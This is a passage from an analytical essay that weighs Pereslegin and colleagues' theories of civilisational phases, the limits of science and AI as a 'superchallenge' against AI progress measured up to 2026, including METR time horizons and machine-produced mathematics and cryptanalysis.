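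Some features of the sophiosphere may also appear long before its *Q* does. Pereslegin and his co-authors expect rapid development of languages and means of translation to mark its growth, and automatic production to support it. Machine translation is already in everyday use, and robotics belongs to the cognitive phase they expect next. They write that humanity has outgrown the sociosystem, but also that the sociosystem's possibilities are far from exhausted, so it is unclear how urgent the change is.

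### AI progress at the end of a J-epoch

In 2025 Korotayev joined Akaev and Ilyin in making a much bolder forecast. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, they put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one", because the dates "surprisingly" coincide with those of the evolutionary singularity. They expect a period of 15 to 20 years in which humanity's path could divide, and they think a close partnership of people and AI would lead it along the better branch. According to Siira, Pereslegin gives a similar length for the present transition, 20 to 22 years.

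The agreement between dates is poor evidence for such a high probability. A curve drawn through the dates of the first stars, the dinosaurs and the steam engine contains no information about how well computers can reason. Korotayev had warned that much of the close match between the singularity dates of different series was coincidence and should not be taken too seriously. The forecast also conflicts with the date of 2106 from the IQ.HSE interview.

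Direct measurements of AI are more informative. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model completes it in half of attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or an eightfold increase each year. At that rate, models would be completing tasks that take a skilled person a full working year by late 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, have since added much longer tasks to the measurements, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

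The doubling time has also become shorter. METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Growth towards a mathematical singularity requires a shrinking doubling time, so this is the best evidence against Pereslegin's view. However, METR has changed its set of tasks and found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is real but that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from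 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had already passed the easier range by March 2025, so the faster doubling since then probably understates how much their improvement has sped up.

The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America describes weaker results where success depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article also mentions another METR study, according to which AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. That would be an early form of the feedback in Good's intelligence explosion.

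Such feedback would also remove one reason for the slowdown that Korotayev describes. In the models behind the population curve, more people meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed still more people to live. This loop weakened when population growth slowed. If machines can do the work of inventors, the loop could start again without population growth.

A defender of the J-epoch theory can reply that rapid growth is to be expected near the end of a J-epoch. Exponential growth adds more in its last few doublings than in all the earlier ones, so a J-epoch looks most impressive shortly before it fails. AI also depends on the kind of economy that Pereslegin and his co-authors consider fragile. The most advanced chips are made largely in Taiwan, in factories that use Dutch machines and materials from many other countries. A war or a long break in trade could stop the growth of computing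 power even if AI research methods were still improving.

This reply makes the theory compatible with present progress, but it also means that present progress is not evidence for it, because growth looks the same before a collapse as before a take-off. A social crisis can take generations to unfold, while time horizons grow about eightfold in a year, so a collapse that began in the 2030s could come too late to prevent the singularity.

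A third possibility is that neither a take-off nor a collapse happens soon. Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of singularity in economics*, argues that if a singularity were close, important economic statistics would already look unusual. Industries whose productivity grows fastest tend to become a smaller part of the economy, so the slower ones increasingly determine the overall rate. Kapeliushnikov concludes that explosive growth, if it ever comes, will not come soon. An economy held back in this way could adopt very capable machines for decades without taking off or collapsing, a possibility the J-epoch theory does not allow for.

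## Artificial intelligence and the limits of knowledge

Good's intelligence explosion requires research to keep getting faster. Pereslegin and his co-authors expect it to slow down, because they think science has run into limits it cannot pass without a new way of thinking. They expect the slowdown to then spread to education, management and production. If they are right and the same limits apply to machines, a singularity would be much less likely.

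### The Leibniz limit

The Leibniz limit is the point past which no single mind can hold all of knowledge together. It is named after the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who died in 1716 and was reputedly the last person who "knew everything". Pereslegin and his co-authors argue that science applies one method to every subject, from crystals to human societies. To allow for the differences between subjects, scientists split into ever narrower specialities, and by the end of the twentieth century there were tens of thousands of disciplines. They compare these disciplines to pieces of a hologram. Each piece shows the whole image at low resolution, but nobody knows how to restore the full picture.

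As a result, disciplines contradict each other. According to the paper, specialists in early human remains draw migration routes across land that specialists in ancient ice say was entirely under glaciers at the time. A subtle error can also spread unnoticed, because nobody can trace the history of every discipline and compare it with the others.

Pereslegin and his co-authors call such contradictions insoluble, which goes too far. Archaeologists in the Americas had a similar problem when they found sites older than the ice-free corridor they thought the first people had come through. Many now believe the first migrants travelled along the Pacific coast. Specialists from several fields worked this out together, though none of them knew everything.

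AI has a modest part in this argument. AI systems could find a meaningful order in a database of all knowledge, and that order should then guide further research. But classifying knowledge does not assemble it into a whole. Pereslegin and his co-authors do not claim that AI could never assemble it, and they think the Leibniz limit can in principle be overcome.

They also define the Leibniz limit as a limit on human thinking. A person can read only a tiny part of the scientific literature, but developers train a single AI model on text from almost every discipline. The model may still fail to connect what it has learned, but not because its training covered too little of the literature. If people can no longer connect knowledge across disciplines and machines can, the Leibniz limit is a reason to expect machines to take over research, which is closer to Vinge's forecast than to a slowdown.

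### The Hodgson limit

Pereslegin and his co-authors consider the Hodgson limit much more serious. A science reaches this limit when its researchers claim to answer every basic question about what exists in their field. They must then either justify the science's foundations or build a more general theory that unites all the existing ones. According to the paper, both attempts produce paradoxes, and the researchers no longer know what they regard as true.

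The first example is set theory, which mathematicians of the late nineteenth century hoped to use as a foundation for their whole subject. A set is a collection of things, and at first any description seemed to define one. This assumption led to paradoxes, the best known of which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If this set contains itself, then it does not, and if it does not, then it does. Mathematicians responded with axioms that restrict which sets exist. These avoid the paradox, but the usual axioms lead to strange theorems. Banach and Tarski, for example, proved that one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as large as the first. Pereslegin and his co-authors think such results take mathematics further from its roots in natural science.

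In physics the trouble began with the light and heat that a perfectly black body gives off. Classical theory gives every possible wave inside a heated cavity the same average energy, *kT*, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. The number of possible waves grows with the square of the frequency, so the total energy is infinite. A hot object would radiate away all its heat almost at once, mostly at very short wavelengths, which is why physicists call the result the ultraviolet catastrophe. In 1900 Max Planck proposed, in what he called an act of despair, that energy comes in packets of size *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency and *h* is another constant. The average energy of a wave then becomes

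*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1).

At low frequencies this is almost equal to *kT*. At high frequencies a single packet needs far more energy than heat usually supplies, so the average falls towards zero and the total is finite.

Planck's idea worked, but it had no justification at the time and conflicted with the wave theory of light. It led to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which no instrument can measure a particle's exact position and exact momentum at the same time. Pereslegin and his co-authors think this breaks the rule that science deals with what it can measure. They add that infinities returned in quantum field theory, where physicists "swept them under the carpet" with a technique called renormalisation.

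These episodes are poor evidence that the growth of knowledge will slow. Physicists and engineers used quantum theory to develop the transistor and the laser, and calculations that rely on renormalisation agree with some experiments to more than ten significant figures. Work on the foundations of mathematics led Alan Turing to the theory of the computer. By the paper's dates, mathematics met the Hodgson limit in the late nineteenth century and physics in the early twentieth, and both then had an exceptionally productive hundred years. Even if scientists learned to calculate without understanding why the calculations work, that would be a limit on the kind of knowledge they gained, whereas the forecast concerns its growth.

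The paper gives less weight to two other limits. Under the Hawking limit, empirical science cannot provide complete knowledge of the universe because of how the universe is built. Under the Nietzsche limit, people cannot know everything because of how human thinking works. Like the Leibniz limit, the Nietzsche limit applies to people but does not necessarily apply to a machine.

Pereslegin and his co-authors expect the crisis of science to make the phase crisis worse. They argue that governments trust science because it was so successful in the last two centuries, and will turn to scientists for help just when science is least reliable. They cite the 2020 pandemic, in which they say every mistaken government decision relied on the conclusions of doctors and virologists. But the successful decisions relied on the same kind of advice, so the example shows only that governments listened to scientists.

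### The superchallenge of AI

The historian Arnold Toynbee described a civilisation as a response to a challenge. Pereslegin and his co-authors add the idea of a superchallenge, which nobody can ignore because it faces every person and society. It comes once, does not depend on the historical period, and can never be removed, because every attempt to overcome it brings it back in another form. They consider death the only superchallenge so far, and see all of human society as a response to it.

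They now count AI as the second. Its local signs are unemployment, the loss of professional skills, a fall in the status of many occupations, including managers, soldiers and scientists, and the destruction of personal identity in a digital world. Behind these lie three broader challenges:

- Machines think more powerfully than people, at least when they handle very large amounts of data.
- Their thinking is of a different, non-human kind.
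- People have an irrational but socially important fear of a dead thing that is conscious, which stories about zombies have long exploited.

The most important effect of AI is that people lose their monopoly on reason, and with it their idea of what makes them human. Unlike death, which threatens human existence itself, AI calls the meaning of that existence into question.

The loss of the human monopoly on reason is a better argument for comparing AI with death than job losses, which alone would not justify the comparison. Power looms also destroyed occupations and their status, but no earlier machine threatened the monopoly on reason. Still, AI fits the definition of a superchallenge less well than death does. It depends on chip factories, power stations and long supply chains, and the theory of phases predicts that a severe crisis destroys key technologies. A deep enough collapse could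 remove AI, at least for some centuries. Pereslegin and his co-authors could reply that people would still know that thinking machines are possible, and so would still doubt their own uniqueness.

They are more concerned about the number of superchallenges than about the challenge from AI, for which the paper gives a horizon of twenty years. They argue that every culture so far has arranged its life around one superchallenge, but that once people can conceive of two independent ones, they can conceive of any number. They suggest that the parts of a culture that respond to no superchallenge may come to define it. They give no examples, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this hypothesis.

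### A route to human extinction

In the paper's discussion of biology, Pereslegin and his co-authors give a condition for human extinction: a more efficient ecosystem with a Meillassoux number of 3 or more and no place for *Homo sapiens*. They do not write there that machines could form such an ecosystem, but two of their other claims make the possibility hard to dismiss.

The first is the loss of the monopoly on reason. If people are no longer the only beings with reason, something else has presumably reached or come close to 3, the value for human reason. The second is their explanation of the present mass extinction, which they attribute less to pollution or greed than to the mere existence of a species with a new property, reason, and a higher value than the rest of life. By the same logic, machines with a higher value than people could displace them without hostility.

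AI's dependence on people weakens the inference. An ecosystem has to maintain and reproduce itself, but AI still needs people to mine its materials, build its hardware and repair its power supply. A second weakness is that the scale puts reason above life, as if anything that reasons must first be alive. A machine that reasons without living has no clear place on the scale, which may be why the paper never assigns AI a number.

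### Pereslegin's doubts about machine intelligence

The account that Siira gives in Finnish is far more sceptical. It attributes to Pereslegin the view that machines of the present "von Neumann" design can never reach human intelligence, let alone consciousness. In this design, which almost all computers share, a processor takes instructions and data from a common memory and carries out the instructions step by step. Pereslegin is said to distinguish three levels:

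| Level | What the machine does | Does it exist, according to Pereslegin? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Performs simple intellectual tasks | Yes |
| Artificial intellect | Produces new knowledge | No |
| Artificial consciousness | Creates knowledge of a different kind | No |

In the same account, Pereslegin compares today's AI to a brilliant child of six or seven who remembers everything but always needs an adult to give its activity meaning. He says that people, unlike machines, are capable of "quantum thinking", in which distant meanings become entangled and produce an insight.

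Siira attributes the argument to information theory but does not set it out. An argument based on the design of computers is hard to make because, given enough time and memory, a von Neumann machine can carry out any computation that any other known kind of computer can, including a quantum computer. The design affects speed and cost. To show that such machines can never match people, one would have to show that the brain does something no computation can reproduce, as Penrose believes, or that reproducing it would take impossibly long. The word "quantum" could strengthen the argument only if Pereslegin means it literally. In the 2023 paper, he and his co-authors use "entanglement" for hidden connections within complex objects and say they do not mean it in its formal sense.

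No Russian original of these remarks has turned up, and Siira's post has no date, so it is unclear which AI systems Pereslegin had in mind. No first-hand statement by him on AI from 2025 or 2026 has turned up either. His author page at the Russian newspaper *Zavtra* lists thirteen articles between August 2024 and June 2026, mostly on war and world politics, and none of the titles mentions AI. In an interview from autumn 2026, *ЕС не готов к войне с Россией* ("The EU is not ready for war with Russia"), Pereslegin (2026) expects Elon Musk to combine work on electric cars, space, and forecasting future wars, but does not include AI, which Musk's companies also develop.

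For *Языковые модели* ("Language models"), Goncharov (2026) interviewed Vasily Gromov of HSE University, who is almost certainly the V. A. Gromov who co-wrote the 2023 paper. Gromov compares human and machine texts on several dozen criteria. He reports that long machine texts combine words differently from human ones, even when the vocabulary is almost the same, and that people more often take an unexpected step and connect distant areas of experience. A language model tends to follow common patterns because it continues a text in ways that its training data make probable. This resembles the contrast that Siira attributes to Pereslegin, but Gromov supports his with measurements of text and does not claim that the design of computers sets a permanent limit.

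### New knowledge in 2026

The claim that machines do not produce new knowledge is now false. According to Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, OpenAI posted the manuscripts on 6 October 2026. In them, an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

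An earlier case comes from cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to break, for example, would take only 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026).

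Neither result fits the description "simple intellectual tasks", and the models ran on ordinary digital hardware. These models have reached the second of Pereslegin's three levels. The results also count against a strict reading of Gromov's view, because the training data contain no ready answer to an unsolved problem. A model might still solve such a problem by combining familiar methods in a new way, but human mathematicians often do the same.

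The comparison with a child is still partly right, because people at OpenAI chose the problems and a researcher worked with Claude on HAWK. But a mathematician who solves a problem that someone else posed still produces new knowledge, and a single prompt is very little guidance.

Pereslegin's best defence is that solving a problem is not the same as understanding it. Tao and colleagues (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, take this position in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. The distinction between solving and understanding is close to the one between classifying knowledge and assembling it into a whole. Hundreds of new manuscripts,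 which few people will have time to read, also take human science further past the Leibniz limit.

This defence doesn't support the claim about the three levels, because the second level requires new knowledge, not understanding. Tao and colleagues are also concerned with what people gain from mathematics, which is a separate question from whether a machine understands its own proof. The 2026 results are weaker evidence that AI can synthesise knowledge across disciplines, since each solved a problem within a technical field. The paper's example suggests a test. An AI system could read the research on early migrations and on ancient ice, find out which is wrong, and explain why in a way that convinces specialists in both fields.

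The manuscripts are also relevant to the danger of copied errors. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, but about 45 per cent came with code that lets a computer check the proof, as the Xena Project (2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. This is possible because mathematicians rebuilt their subject on explicit rules after the paradoxes of set theory. That rebuilding, which Pereslegin and his co-authors present as a retreat, now allows machines to add to mathematics without anyone having to take their work on trust.

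### A tool and a superchallenge

The view that a machine always needs people to give it meaning is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a challenge on the scale of death. The two views may belong to different people, since the superchallenge comes from a joint paper and the image of the child from Siira's report about Pereslegin. The interview Goncharov published is subtitled "Vasily Gromov on the superchallenges of the age of artificial intelligence", so Gromov may be the main source of the idea that AI is a superchallenge.

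If Pereslegin holds both views, he could reconcile them by arguing that his reported doubts concern machines of the present design, while a later design might end the human monopoly on reason. But the 2023 paper describes humanity as already facing the superchallenge, and attributes clear advantages over human thinking even to the AI of its day.

Gromov offers a better way to combine them. He argues that people must remain the "order parameter" of their joint evolution with AI, a term from the theory of complex systems for a quantity that sets the direction of many connected processes. If machines take over that role, people will begin to adapt their wishes to whatever the machines generate. A tool without goals of its own could then threaten the meaning of human life because people stopped setting goals for it. Gromov expects machines to take over a huge class of standard tasks, while human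 value shifts to tasks where analogies no longer work.

The two views are therefore compatible only while such places remain. Gromov gave the interview about six weeks after OpenAI posted its manuscripts, which had already shown that machines could do part of research mathematics. People still choose most of the problems, but choosing a promising problem is also an intellectual task. Neither Gromov nor Siira's account of Pereslegin gives a convincing reason why machines could not learn it.
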